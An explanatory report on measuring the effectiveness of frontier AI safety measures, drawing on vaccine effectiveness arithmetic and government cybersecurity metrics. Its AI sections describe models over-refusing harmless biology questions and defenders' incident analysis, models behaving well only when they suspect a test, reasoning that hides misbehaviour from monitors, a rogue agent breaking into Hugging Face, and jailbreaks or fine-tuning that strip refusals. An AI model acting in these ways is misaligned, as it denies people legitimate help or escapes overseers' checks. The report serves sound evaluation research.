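# Measuring whether safety measures for frontier AI models work

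## What it means for a safety measure to work

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as the latest versions of Claude, GPT or Gemini. A model that can help a student with organic chemistry or find a bug in a company's software may also be able to help someone culture a dangerous virus or break into that company's network. A model that works on its own, as an agent, can also do damage that nobody asked for. A safety measure is anything a developer does to reduce such harm. A safeguard is a safety measure meant to stop people from misusing a model, such as training it to refuse certain requests.

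Developers have many safety measures to choose from but know much less about how well they work. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and organisations, lists the limited evidence on how safeguards perform in real use as a key challenge for policymakers.

### The families of safety measures

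Developers can act earliest on the training data, for example by removing detailed virology papers before training. They can also try to make the finished model forget what it learned from such papers ("unlearning"). Both methods aim to leave the model with no dangerous knowledge to pass on. Unlearning is fragile because a little further training on a small dataset may bring the knowledge back, according to *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers. Removing everything with a dangerous use would also spoil the model for vaccine research. So developers also train the model's behaviour, rewarding it for declining harmful requests and for keeping to its instructions when it works alone. The model should then refuse to help a poisoner even if it could. But it keeps the ability to help, and further training on a few dozen harmful examples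 is sometimes enough to undo the refusals.

A filter is a separate program, often a smaller language model, that reads users' requests and the model's answers and blocks harmful content before it reaches the model or the user. A monitor checks a model's inputs, reasoning or actions and flags suspected harm so that staff can close an account or halt an agent. A filter that checks each question separately will probably miss a user who splits a forbidden task into twenty innocent-looking questions, but a monitor that reviews stored logs should catch that user.

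Access limits reserve the riskiest abilities for people whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. They should let a vetted virologist work while keeping unvetted users out. Sandboxing runs an agent in a closed computing environment, with no internet access and no files it could damage, so that any harm it does stays inside.

The last family of measures is meant to prevent theft of the weights, the billions of numbers a model learns in training and needs to run. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own hardware without the developer's filters, monitors and account bans, and can also remove its refusals. Developers of open-weight models give up this protection by publishing the weights for anyone to download. Tech Against Terrorism, a British nonprofit, gave Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 8B a score of 97 out of 100 for refusing terrorism-related requests. A copy with its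 refusals removed scored about 3, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*.

### Four questions that people confuse

Someone who says that a safety measure "works" may be answering any of these:

1. Is it in place?
2. Does it work in a test?
3. Does it keep working against people or models that adapt to it?
4. Does it reduce harm in the world?

For example, a developer can confirm that a filter for dangerous biology questions is in place by showing that it runs on every request. This does not test whether the filter can recognise a dangerous question.

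*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models on 398 risky biology prompts, running each prompt ten times per model. Three other models voted on whether each answer contained the substance of what the prompt had asked for. Refusal rates ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Such results can become outdated quickly. When the researchers retested four of the models in July 2026, weeks after the first runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate had risen from 45.5% to 73.5% and GPT-5.5's had fallen from 67.2% to 52.3%.

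Each prompt in that test was independent, and nobody reworded a refused request and tried again. A determined person would do this to find a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to comply with a request its safeguards should block. Bengio and colleagues describe one project that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Attackers find new jailbreaks even as developers train models against the known ones. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the British government's AI testing body, the AI Security Institute, therefore recommends that developers reassess their safeguards regularly after release.

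Some models now recognise that they are probably being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test will pass even if the safety measure doesn't work. Training can also teach a model to write harmless-looking reasoning, which prevents a monitor that reads the reasoning from detecting misbehaviour.

A filter that survives all this may still do little to make anyone safer. Three in five of the more than 130 models that Tech Against Terrorism tested failed its benchmark, but CBS News reports that the benchmark records only whether a model supplies the requested information, not whether anyone could use it to carry out an attack. Tech Against Terrorism found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups had used the models, apart from one extremist chatbot. Marshall and colleagues similarly caution that their refusal rates are evidence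 of what information a person could get, not of how much it would help.

Medicine has separate words for part of this gap. The Public Health Communications Collaborative distinguishes a vaccine's efficacy, the protection measured in a clinical trial, from its effectiveness, the protection it gives under real-world conditions.

### Effectiveness as a comparison

Vaccine research also supplies the arithmetic. Halloran, Struchiner and Longini (1997), in *Study Designs for Evaluating Different Efficacy and Effectiveness Aspects of Vaccines*, give the usual formula as 1 minus the relative risk, which is the risk among vaccinated people divided by the risk among unvaccinated people. The same formula serves for a safety measure:

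effectiveness = 1 − (harm rate with the safety measure ÷ harm rate without it)

Suppose testers make 100 attempts to get instructions for a harmful task from a model with no filter, and 20 succeed. With the filter on, 4 of another 100 attempts succeed. The filter's effectiveness in this test is 1 − (4 ÷ 20) = 0.8, or 80%.

The 4% alone would have been almost useless for judging the filter. If only 5 attempts had succeeded without the filter, the same 4 successes with it would mean an effectiveness of 20%, because the model was failing to help for other reasons. An effectiveness of zero means that the safety measure changed nothing, and a negative one means that it made matters worse. Even a high percentage can leave many successful attempts: if people made a million such attempts in a year, 40,000 would succeed despite a filter with 80% effectiveness.

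Judging whether a safety measure works requires knowing what would happen without it. This is easy to find out in a test, because the testers have the same model with the filter off. Outside the test, nobody can observe what would have happened without the measure, but some developers have begun to estimate it. The Frontier Model Forum describes estimates of how much a set of safety measures reduces risk compared with "an unmitigated baseline". These estimates combine test results with experts' guesses about how many attackers there are and how hard they will try.

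### When refused users go elsewhere

One thing those estimates have to deal with is displacement, the movement of refused users to other models. Let the 100 attempts now come from 100 real people, one each. Without the filter, 20 get what they want. With it, 4 do, and the filter stops 16 who would otherwise have succeeded. Suppose that 12 of those 16 try another model and 8 succeed there. Then 12 people out of 100 have the instructions, and the filter's effectiveness in the world is 1 − (12 ÷ 20) = 40%, half of what the test showed. If all 16 succeeded elsewhere, the filter would have prevented nothing, and the test would still give 80%. In general,

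effectiveness in the world = effectiveness in the test × (1 − *d*)

where *d* is the share of stopped users who succeed by another route. The formula assumes that the test reproduced real attempts faithfully, which is generous.

The size of *d* depends first on whether a substitute model will answer, and for biology questions one will. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 risky prompts in a test by Marshall and colleagues. Adding five more models raised the total only to 388, so a "model shopper" would gain little by trying the others.

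The substitute must also be good enough, and the evidence on this is more mixed. Anthropic tested how often models could write a complete working attack on the Chrome browser. GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, succeeded in 50 of 410 runs, compared with 56 for Anthropic's own Mythos, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. Two other popular open-weight models scored zero, and running GLM-5.3 at a useful speed takes a lot of computing power.

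Some attackers switch models when safeguards get in their way. The security company ReliaQuest (2026) found criminals complaining on their forums about the guardrails on Claude, Grok and ChatGPT, and turning to uncensored open-weight models that are less capable but more predictable. The Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 gave reporters a similar account of Chinese hackers, who it said like DeepSeek for its low cost and weak guardrails. Its chief analyst said Western models are "highly sought-after" but take far more effort to bypass, according to The Straits Times' *China’s hackers use DeepSeek for attacks, researchers say*. If these accounts are right, safeguards reduce harm by pushing some attackers onto worse tools, but by less than a refusal test would suggest.

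*Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* (2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that most documented criminal use so far has involved closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. This may partly reflect who does the documenting. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI can monitor their own services, but nobody can monitor a model running on a criminal's own computer in the same way.

 

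Anthropic's own record is just as hard to interpret. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) covers notable cases from December 2025 to August 2026. All of them involved the company's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and only one, a case of illicit copying, involved the Fable or Mythos-class models, which have stricter safeguards against hacking. Those safeguards may have deterred attackers, but attackers may also have used Anthropic's less guarded models instead, or misused the stricter ones without being detected.

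Displacement will differ between kinds of users. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic model of open-weight release, covers safeguards that a skilled user can remove. These can still be worth having because they deter some opportunists who won't bother to remove them. In the model, they are worthwhile when the misuse they deter, plus any advantage in avoiding irreversible harm, outweighs the hindrance to defenders and the other benefits lost.

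Developers use this kind of comparison in their own decisions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's safety framework, under which the company considers "the baseline risk from other deployments" when judging whether its safeguards suffice. This reasoning is sound for a single developer, but it is risky if all developers follow it, because each could relax its safeguards on the grounds that another model already answers a given question, and soon every model would answer it. OpenAI tries to prevent this by promising to stay more protective than the rival. Bengio and colleagues warn of a related problem with open-weight releases, where small additions to risk can accumulate into a large one.

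### Whose attack, and what to count

If the testers in the example typed each question once, as a curious amateur might, the 80% figure applies only to that kind of attacker. A trained chemist who splits the task into ten harmless-looking questions might get past the same filter most of the time. The filter has no effect on a group that has stolen the weights, because they can run the model without it. A figure for the filter's effectiveness is therefore meaningless without a threat model, a description of who might cause harm, with what resources, by what route and for what purpose.

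Developers have to define the threat model before they test a safety measure, because it determines whom the testers should imitate, how long they may try, and whether "harm" means a forbidden answer, a working weapon or an injured person. A developer who defines it afterwards can choose the attacker against whom the safety measure did best. The AI Security Institute's procedure therefore begins with a statement of requirements, where it recommends naming the threat actors and assumptions. According to the Frontier Model Forum, many developers give testers at least as much access as they expect real attackers to have, so that the estimates are conservative.

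The choice of what to count matters as much. An output metric counts what was done, such as the number of accounts a developer banned for misuse. An outcome metric measures the intended result, such as a fall in the number of organisations that intruders robbed with a model's help. The two can give very different results. In one case that Anthropic describes, criminals broke into a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. The developer would record this case as one success if it counted disrupted operations, but as about 200 failures if it counted victims.

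Output metrics, such as the number of bans, are popular because a developer can collect them from its own systems. But a rise in bans may mean that the monitor has improved or that more criminals have arrived, and a fall may mean that criminals have given up or learned to hide. Test results, such as attack success rates, are more closely related to harm outside the test, but they don't measure it directly. Direct evidence has to come from incidents and from trials with a comparison group.

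### What a safety measure costs

A filter that blocked every request would score 100% on a test that counted only refusals, so Marshall and colleagues added 144 harmless biology prompts to their risky ones. Most of the 52 models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strictest model on the risky prompts, answered 76.3%, and its mistaken refusals clustered on questions about sensitive subjects.

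Refusals of this kind can themselves cause harm. In July 2026 an agent built with OpenAI technology broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* reports that leading American models refused to analyse the attack data because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so the company used the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead. Any damage that occurs because a refusal delays defenders belongs in the formula's harm rate with the safety measure.

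A model can refuse more risky prompts and still answer harmless ones about as often. Between the two runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of risky biology prompts rose by 28 percentage points, while its rate of answering harmless ones changed by no more than about 2 points.

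## How information security defines and tracks effectiveness

A company that installs a firewall and then has no known breaches for a year cannot tell from that alone whether the firewall kept anyone out. Security staff have faced this problem for much longer than AI developers have. They use the term "control" for any countermeasure that manages a risk, such as patching (installing fixes for known software flaws) or multi-factor login (requiring a second proof of identity besides the password). NIST, the US government's standards agency, first published a guide to security metrics in 2003. Federal law requires a yearly independent judgement of whether each federal agency's security is effective.

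### What counts as a measurement

NIST published its current *Measurement Guide for Information Security*, Special Publication 800-55, in December 2024 (Schroeder, Trinh and Pillitteri, 2024). The guide reserves the word "measurement" for obtaining quantitative values by quantitative methods. It calls the resulting number a "measure", which is unrelated to the "measure" in "safety measure". It defines a "metric" as a number or other finding that an organisation tracks against a target to make decisions.

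Assessment is a wider term than measurement and covers any judgement against set criteria. Suppose an auditor checks whether a company closes the accounts of people who leave. She might rate the risk as "medium", which is a qualitative assessment. She might give the company 3 out of 5 for managing its accounts, which is semi-quantitative, because the 3 means nothing to someone who hasn't seen the scale. Or she might find that 2% of authorised accounts belong to former employees, which is a quantitative assessment. Schroeder and colleagues accept only this last kind as measurement.

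A "level 3" rating fails their test because the 3 stands for a set of qualities, such as having written policies and following them. An agency could rename the levels A to E without losing any information. The step from level 2 to level 3 may not remove as much risk as the step from 3 to 4. Nor can anyone say that an agency at level 4 is twice as secure as one at level 2, the way twelve days is twice as long as six. In the psychologist S. S. Stevens's classification, which the guide adapts, such levels form an ordinal scale, meaning that they have an order but no fixed distances between them. An ordinal scale supports a median but not a mean, which requires equal intervals, yet the US government averages its levels.

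The rating can still be a metric, since the definition of a metric includes assessment results as well as measurements. Schroeder and colleagues expect most organisations to mix all three kinds of assessment, and they recommend qualitative assessment for questions that a number can't meaningfully answer. They are more worried about numbers that an organisation adopts just because they are available. They advise leaving out a number unless it directly illustrates how a control performs or tracks a material risk.

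### From controls in place to effects

The 2008 edition of the guide divided security metrics into three types. Radack, in *Using Performance Measurements to Evaluate and Strengthen Information System Security*, summarises them as progress in putting controls in place, the results of those controls, and the effect of security on an organisation's mission. NIST gave examples of each:

- **Implementation:** the percentage of systems whose password policies meet the requirements.
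- **Effectiveness/efficiency:** the percentage of security incidents that badly configured access controls caused.
- **Impact:** the percentage of an agency's information system budget that goes to security.

Implementation metrics are output metrics, and they come first because they are the easiest to collect. NIST expected them to reach 100% and stay there, and an organisation should then turn to the other two types. Radack notes that targets for those are harder to set because they have no obvious equivalent of 100%.

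The effectiveness example, the percentage of incidents caused by badly configured access controls, can fall even when the controls haven't improved. If they caused 10 of 50 incidents last year and 10 of 100 this year, the metric has fallen from 20% to 10%, although the controls let through just as many incidents and the total doubled. The impact example is odder, because a budget share shows executives what security costs, and an agency could double that share without stopping a single intruder.

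When the guide came out, Alan Paller, research director of the SANS Institute, a security training body, called some of its examples poor, according to Nextgov's *NIST updates guidelines for measuring information security* (2008). He singled out the percentage of security employees who had received security training as the worst. The 2024 edition omits the appendix of sample metrics. It also separates effectiveness (how well a control works) from efficiency (how quickly it works), which makes four types of measure. It still uses the budget share as its general example of an impact measure.

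NIST's catalogue of controls, Special Publication 800-53, defines effectiveness more fully, as the extent to which controls are implemented correctly, operate as intended and produce the desired outcome. This goes well beyond counting, but unlike the vaccine formula, it doesn't compare outcomes with and without the control. A control can operate as intended in an organisation that would have suffered no breach without it. Most metrics that security teams track also leave out this comparison.

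### Four common metrics and how to improve them without improving security

**Patch coverage** is the share of systems with up-to-date patches. If 190 of a company's 200 computers are up to date, coverage is 95%. The figure shows whether the patching routine reaches most machines, and a sudden drop is good evidence that the routine has broken down. It doesn't show which ten machines are unpatched. An intruder needs only one way in, so one unpatched server that faces the internet matters more than ten unpatched laptops in storage.

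The reported figure can overstate coverage because the denominator includes only listed computers. Suppose the company owns another 50 computers that nobody has listed or patched. True coverage is then 190 ÷ 250 = 76%, while the reported figure stays at 95%. Managers could also raise the reported figure to 100% by declaring the ten listed but unpatched computers obsolete and removing them from the list, while leaving them plugged in. Large organisations do have gaps in their lists. ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Rates IRS Cybersecurity Not Effective for FY 2026* reports that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, could not give auditors an inventory of its critical software in 2026.

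**Mean time to remediate** is the average time from finding a flaw to fixing it. Schroeder and colleagues consider it more informative about patching than the number of flaws fixed in a year, which rises whenever there are more flaws to fix. Suppose a team fixes five flaws after 2, 3, 4, 5 and 86 days. The mean is 100 ÷ 5 = 20 days, although the team fixed four of the five in less than a week. The median, 4 days, describes the usual case better but doesn't reflect the 86-day flaw, which is probably the one an attacker would have used.

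The average excludes flaws that are still open. Suppose the same team has a sixth flaw that it has ignored for 200 days. If it fixes that flaw today, security improves but the mean rises from 20 days to 300 ÷ 6 = 50. If it leaves the flaw open and instead fixes fifteen trivial ones in one day each, the mean falls to 115 ÷ 20 = 5.75 days. A manager who rewards a low mean therefore gives the team a reason to leave the old flaw open.

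A deadline removes part of this incentive, as long as overdue flaws stay in the count. With a 30-day limit, the team has fixed four of six flaws on time, or 67%, whether or not it closes the old one. Federal agencies have such a limit for critical flaws. Auditors sampled seven IRS systems and found critical flaws past the limit on six, according to FedScoop's *Despite upgrades, IRS cyber program still ‘not effective,’ watchdog says*. But this figure counts a system with one overdue flaw the same as a system with a hundred, so an agency with six small lapses could get the same result as one that hardly patches.

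**Mean time to detect** is the average time that a problem exists before anyone finds it. If a company discovers four intrusions after 1, 2, 3 and 30 days, the mean is 36 ÷ 4 = 9 days. This gives a rough idea of how long intruders have to look around and copy files. Investigators usually have to reconstruct the starting date from logs, so each figure is partly an estimate.

The larger problem is that the average includes only detected intrusions. If the company switches off the system that caught the slow intruder, the 30-day case drops out and the mean falls to 2 days. If it instead hires better investigators, who find a spy after 300 days, the mean rises to 336 ÷ 5, or about 67 days. Attackers can also shift the mean, because a gang that locks a company's files and demands a ransom reveals its own intrusion. The company can partly avoid this problem by staging its own intrusions, because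 it then knows how many there were to find.

**The click rate in a phishing test** is the share of employees who click a link in a fake malicious email that their employer sends. If 200 of 1,000 employees click, the rate is 20%. Unlike the other three metrics, it comes from an experiment on real behaviour, and it can help identify departments that need help. But the result depends heavily on the email. Schroeder and colleagues warn that a poorly designed test may produce a better success rate but measure less well whether staff would recognise a good forgery.

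In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho, Mirian and colleagues ran ten simulated phishing campaigns at a large American healthcare organisation. About 2% of recipients fell for an email about their Outlook password, and about 31% fell for one about a change in vacation policy. A security manager who used the vacation email in spring and the password email in autumn could report a fifteenfold improvement even if staff had learned nothing.

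A real improvement in the click rate may also matter less than it seems. If each of 300 employees has an independent 5% chance of clicking a link in a phishing email, an attacker who writes to all of them will almost certainly get at least one click. If training cuts the chance to 1%, the probability of at least one click is still 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The fivefold improvement barely protects the company from an attacker who needs only one password, though it leaves fewer stolen passwords to deal with. The improvement would be worth more if employees also reported the email quickly, but the click rate doesn't measure reporting.

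All four metrics can help a team find its own weaknesses. They become less reliable when someone else uses them to judge the team's performance, and the US government does something close to this every year.

### How American inspectors rate an agency's security

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014, or FISMA, requires a yearly independent evaluation of each federal agency's security. The agency's inspector general, an internal watchdog, usually carries it out or hires an auditor to do so. The criteria come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office. OMB's *FY 2025 Inspector General FISMA Reporting Metrics* (2025) has 25 questions, of which inspectors ask 20 "core" ones every year. For each, the inspector places the agency on a five-level maturity scale:

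| Level | Name | What the agency does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ad hoc | Reacts to problems without formal policies |
| 2 | Defined | Has written policies but follows them inconsistently |
| 3 | Consistently implemented | Follows its policies but lacks evidence on whether they work |
| 4 | Managed and measurable | Collects evidence on how well its policies work and changes them accordingly |
| 5 | Optimized | Has made its policies routine and regularly updates them as threats and needs change |

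OMB regards level 4 or above as effective. Inspectors still used this scale in fiscal 2026, with the previous year's questions. For example, the *FY26 Gulf Coast Ecosystem Restoration Council FISMA Evaluation Report* (2026), from the Treasury's Office of Inspector General, rated that small agency effective.

Inspectors average the levels to reach an overall result. In OMB's worked example for one group of questions, three answers at level 4 and two at level 3 average 3.6. Under NIST's definitions, the levels are labels. The distance between them isn't fixed, so 3.6 doesn't mean an agency is six-tenths of the way from level 3 to level 4. OMB seems aware that the average is imprecise, because it tells inspectors not to round it automatically and lets them call an agency effective below level 4 if this suits the agency's risks. In its hypothetical example, an inspector passes one area at 3.6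 and fails another at 3.4.

OMB has also tried a weighted formula. It doubles the average score for "foundational" questions, such as whether the agency knows what systems it has, adds the average for the remaining core questions, and divides by three. An agency with 2.5 on the foundational questions and 3.7 on the rest would score (2 × 2.5 + 3.7) ÷ 3 = 2.9. The extra weight makes sense because patch coverage is worth little without a list of computers, but the formula still averages ordinal levels.

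GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2024), from Congress's audit office, reports that 8 of 23 large civilian agencies had effective security programmes in fiscal 2022. GAO says the share ranged from 22% to 30% between 2017 and 2020. Agencies and inspectors told GAO that some of the metrics do not always evaluate security accurately.

Recent results for individual agencies are similarly mixed. The auditing firm EY rated the Department of Health and Human Services "not effective" for the sixth year running in fiscal 2025, according to HHS OIG. The Department of Housing and Urban Development reached level 3, averaging 3.13 on the core questions, according to HUD OIG. EPA OIG's *Audit of the EPA's Compliance with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2026) put the Environmental Protection Agency at level 4 overall, with level 4 scores on 19 of 25 questions, but also identified deficiencies.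 In November 2026 the Peace Corps was still at level 2, according to MeriTalk's *Peace Corps IG Finds Cyber Weaknesses in 9 of 10 Security Domains*.

These ratings mainly describe process. Level 4 requires an agency to collect evidence about its policies and act on it, but no level requires the agency to show that fewer intruders got in. An agency that carefully tracked a rising number of break-ins and revised its policies after each one would largely fit the description of level 4. Staff may also still fall for phishing at an agency whose training is rated highly. The Peace Corps reached level 4 in security training for the first time while three recommendations about phishing risks, which followed from a staged attack on its systems, remained open.

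An agency can score differently across areas, which a single overall grade would hide. The IRS's auditors gave it the top level for handling incidents, partly because it can reroute its network to isolate and mislead attackers. They gave it 2.6 for protection, the area that includes the overdue critical flaws. FedScoop reported that the Small Business Administration had a similar profile in fiscal 2025, with an "optimized" rating for incident response and level 2 in six other areas.

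The rating does take some account of outcomes, however. OMB tells inspectors to consider security incidents, vulnerability scans and penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in. It also encourages them to look at the practical effect of a weak control rather than just noting that it exists. The overdue flaws at the IRS did count against the agency. Each inspector decides how much weight to give such evidence, so two agencies with the same grade may have earned it in different ways.

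Agencies dispute what the evaluations capture. The Department of Veterans Affairs rejected all 19 recommendations of its fiscal 2025 audit, calling the audit "a snapshot in time", according to FedScoop's *VA fails watchdog FISMA audit on IT security, but agency disagrees*. It said it had cut the number of repair plans more than a year old by 93%. That percentage alone doesn't show whether the department fixed the old weaknesses or only closed the paperwork.

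Incident counts alone don't show whether defences work. US federal agencies reported 32,211 incidents in fiscal 2023, 9.9% more than the year before, according to ExecutiveGov's *Latest FISMA report shows increase in cyber incident reports in FY 2023*. Most were minor, and agencies had adopted more defences over the same period. More attacks, better detection or more diligent reporting could each have produced this increase, even if every new defence had worked.

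### Which controls reduce breaches?

To measure whether a security control works, researchers can compare organisations that have it with similar ones that don't. Few companies would leave half their computers unprotected for a study, so most researchers study organisations or users who decided for themselves whether to use the control.

In *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, Meyer, Romero and colleagues (2023) studied Microsoft business accounts that had shown suspicious activity. They compared accounts with and without a second login step and checked samples by hand to see which ones attackers had taken over. They estimated that the second step cut the risk of takeover by 99.22% overall, and by 98.56% for accounts whose passwords had already leaked. The researchers worked at Microsoft, which sells the product. Users who turn on the second step may also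 be more careful in other ways, though that alone could hardly explain an effect this large.

Insurers can compare whole organisations. In *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023), the broker Marsh McLennan matched companies' answers to a long security questionnaire with their later insurance claims. Companies that used hardening, which means switching off unneeded functions and tightening default settings, were 5.58 times less likely to have an incident than those that didn't. Companies with multi-factor login on all important access were only 1.4 times less likely to have one. The vaccine formula gives an effectiveness of about 82% for hardening (1 − 1 ÷ 5.58) and 29% for multi-factor login (1 − 1 ÷ 1.4).

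The 99% and 29% figures for the same control aren't strictly comparable, because the two studies used different populations and methods. They also measured different outcomes. Microsoft's researchers looked at whether attackers took over a particular account, while an insurer looks at whether anything went wrong anywhere in the company. An attacker who fails at the login page can try an unpatched server or bribe an employee, which is another example of displacement, here between routes into the same victim.

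The insurance figures also have weaknesses. Companies that want cheap cover have a reason to overstate their security when they answer an insurer's questions. Companies that do hardening well probably do many other things well, so the effect attributed to hardening includes the effect of those too. Insurers also turn away badly protected applicants, so the data leaves them out. Coalition, an American insurer, avoids the first problem by scanning its customers' systems from the internet. Its *2024 Cyber Claims Report* found that customers with a certain Cisco security device exposed to the internet were nearly five times as likely to make a claim as others. Attackers may have got in through the device, or the companies that exposed it may have had older equipment and fewer staff to look after it.

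In *Quantifying Cyber Risk*, Woods and Böhme (2021) reviewed the research on such questions and sorted the studies using a causal model in which the rate of compromise depends on how secure an organisation is, how exposed it is, and how much attackers threaten it. Researchers cannot observe these factors directly and see only indicators of them, such as patching habits or the number of computers online. Woods and Böhme show that simple correlations then produce the absurd result that organisations which spend more on security or install more updates suffer more compromises.

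An invented example shows how this happens. Take 2,000 companies, half of which attackers rarely target and half of which they target often. A control halves the risk of a breach in both groups, but the companies under frequent attack are much more likely to have bought it:

| Companies | With the control | Breached | Without it | Breached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely attacked | 200 | 2 (1%) | 800 | 16 (2%) |
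| Often attacked | 800 | 80 (10%) | 200 | 40 (20%) |
| All | 1,000 | 82 (8.2%) | 1,000 | 56 (5.6%) |

The control's effectiveness is 50% within each group. A researcher who looked only at the bottom row would calculate 1 − (8.2 ÷ 5.6), or about −46%, and conclude that the control causes breaches. Comparing companies under similar threat corrects the error in this example. In real data the threat is hard to observe, and confounding can also make a control look more effective than it is, as it probably does with hardening.

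Among the reviewed studies that accounted for threat and exposure, security was important in explaining which organisations attackers compromised, especially where researchers combined several indicators of it. This is plausible, because any single indicator, such as patch coverage, is a noisy sign of how well a company protects itself. But combining indicators makes it harder to tell how much each control contributes.

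Random assignment deals with confounding more thoroughly, and security researchers can sometimes arrange it. In an eight-month experiment, Ho and colleagues randomly assigned more than 19,500 healthcare employees to different kinds of phishing training or to none. Trained employees failed the simulated attacks only about 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones. The researchers also found no significant link between having recently completed the yearly security course and avoiding the fake emails. An organisation that tracked only completion rates would have had no reason to doubt that its training worked. The trial is also limited because it measured clicks in a test rather than breaches.

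The evidence for multi-factor login is strong. The evidence for hardening systems and patching them promptly is reasonable but confounded, and the usual phishing training looks weak.

### Can anyone show that a control is unnecessary?

Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, thinks much security advice has a deeper problem than poor data. In *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016), he starts from the premise that one successful attack proves a system insecure, but no observation can prove it secure, because an untried attack might still succeed.

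In general, experience can refute claims that a security control is sufficient, but not claims that it is necessary. For example, a single break-in through a guessed 12-character password would refute the claim that 12 characters are enough. Refuting the claim that a password must have at least 12 characters to be secure would require a secure account with a shorter password. If an account with an eight-character password went ten years without a break-in, a defender of the rule could still say the owner was lucky, and nothing observable about the account would settle the matter.

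Herley draws two practical consequences. First, security requirements can only grow, and mistakes accumulate, because any new attack, real or imagined, is a reason to add a control but no observation is a reason to remove one. Second, organisations have no systematic way to rank their controls. If all 200 controls on a list are "necessary", a company that can afford only 50 can only compare one set of assumptions with another.

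*Practicing a Science of Security* (Spring, Moore and Pym, 2017) argues that common doubts about whether security can be a science rest on an overly strict view of science, one that philosophers have largely modified or abandoned. Researchers in other fields also build knowledge from structured observation and explanations of how things work, and they evaluate those explanations in many ways. On this view, security researchers can learn a good deal about a control by studying how it works, even if they never observe a "secure" system.

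The history of password expiry supports them. For years, organisations made staff change their passwords every few months to lock out any intruder who had stolen an old one. Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010), in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, tested this reasoning on more than 7,700 university accounts. They could work out at least 41% of the new passwords from the old ones within seconds, because people make small, predictable changes. NIST advised against routine password changes in 2017. So evidence did help to end the case for a control, at least in this instance. Herley could answer that the study never showed expiry to be unnecessary, but showing that it did little of what people wanted from it was enough to make the decision.

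This suggests that it is more practical to ask how much a control reduces the rate of harm than whether the control is necessary. For example, data could refute the claim that multi-factor login cuts account takeovers by at least 90%. Herley's argument doesn't rule out such claims, and an organisation needs them to rank its controls. Mathematical proof is another option for some systems. A cryptographer can prove that breaking a cipher is as hard as solving a certain mathematical problem, but the proof holds only under its assumptions and doesn't cover an attacker who steals the key.

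The statistical reply works best for common attacks. Suppose 300 similar organisations lack a certain control and none is breached in a year. If each had an independent 1% risk, the chance of seeing no breach would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A yearly risk close to 1% is therefore compatible with the data, so the lack of breaches doesn't show that the organisations can do without the control. For a harm that might strike one organisation in 10,000 each year, the same record would provide almost no evidence about whether the control matters. Attackers may also change their methods, so even a well-estimated rate could be out of date.

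## What audits of government cybersecurity found missing

The best evidence in information security is about single controls, such as multi-factor login. Governments run programmes that combine dozens of controls with new laws, police operations and training, and they have to justify the cost to a legislature. Auditors in the United States and Britain have repeatedly found that officials could list what they had done but couldn't show whether it had reduced harm. AI developers therefore can't take a ready-made set of outcome metrics from cybersecurity.

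### A national strategy without outcome metrics

The White House published a National Cybersecurity Strategy in March 2023 and a plan for carrying it out that July. The plan divides the strategy's 27 objectives into 69 initiatives, each with a responsible agency and a completion date. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which Congress created in 2021, coordinates the work and must by law assess how effectively agencies carry out the strategy.

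In February 2024 GAO reported on whether the two documents had the features a national strategy should have. Its auditors read the documents, interviewed the office's staff, and checked what they found against six features that GAO had drawn up in 2004 for strategies against terrorism. The strategy and plan fully addressed four of them:

- a stated purpose, scope and method
- a definition of the problem and an assessment of the risks
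- links to other strategies and plans
- clear roles and coordination between agencies

They only partially addressed the other two. They set goals and deadlines but no outcome metrics, and they discussed resources but did not estimate the initiatives' costs.

An audit of this kind checks what documents contain, so a strategy could have all six features and still not stop any attacks. But nobody could tell whether it had failed without outcome metrics, or compare initiatives' value for money without knowing their costs.

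The office's staff told GAO that their overall metric would be the percentage of initiatives completed on time. By the end of fiscal 2023, agencies had finished 10 of the 11 initiatives then due, or 91%. This metric is a reasonable way to spot delays, but it is a poor measure of security because it gives disrupting ransomware gangs (criminals who lock a victim's files and demand payment) the same weight as publishing a diplomatic strategy. Agencies could also raise the percentage by setting later deadlines.

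The gap was an old one. GAO had found performance metrics missing from the government's cybersecurity strategy documents in 2013, and again in 2020.

### "An open research problem"

The staff said it was not yet feasible to develop outcome metrics. GAO disagreed and offered three examples:

- For a new rule on reporting cyber incidents, the office could count the alerts that agencies produce from the reports, and survey the recipients about the effect on their security.
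- For an initiative to strengthen a task force against cybercriminals, it could count the task force's operations and time them.
- For the initiative on ransomware, it could use figures that the Treasury already collects. The reported total for 2021 was about $886 million.

The National Cyber Director's office replied in writing that these were output metrics and that developing outcome metrics "remains an open research problem", as quoted in The Stack's *White House's National Cybersecurity Strategy rapped over lack of "performance measures"*. The office accepted output metrics as a proxy for outcome metrics, but not as a substitute for them.

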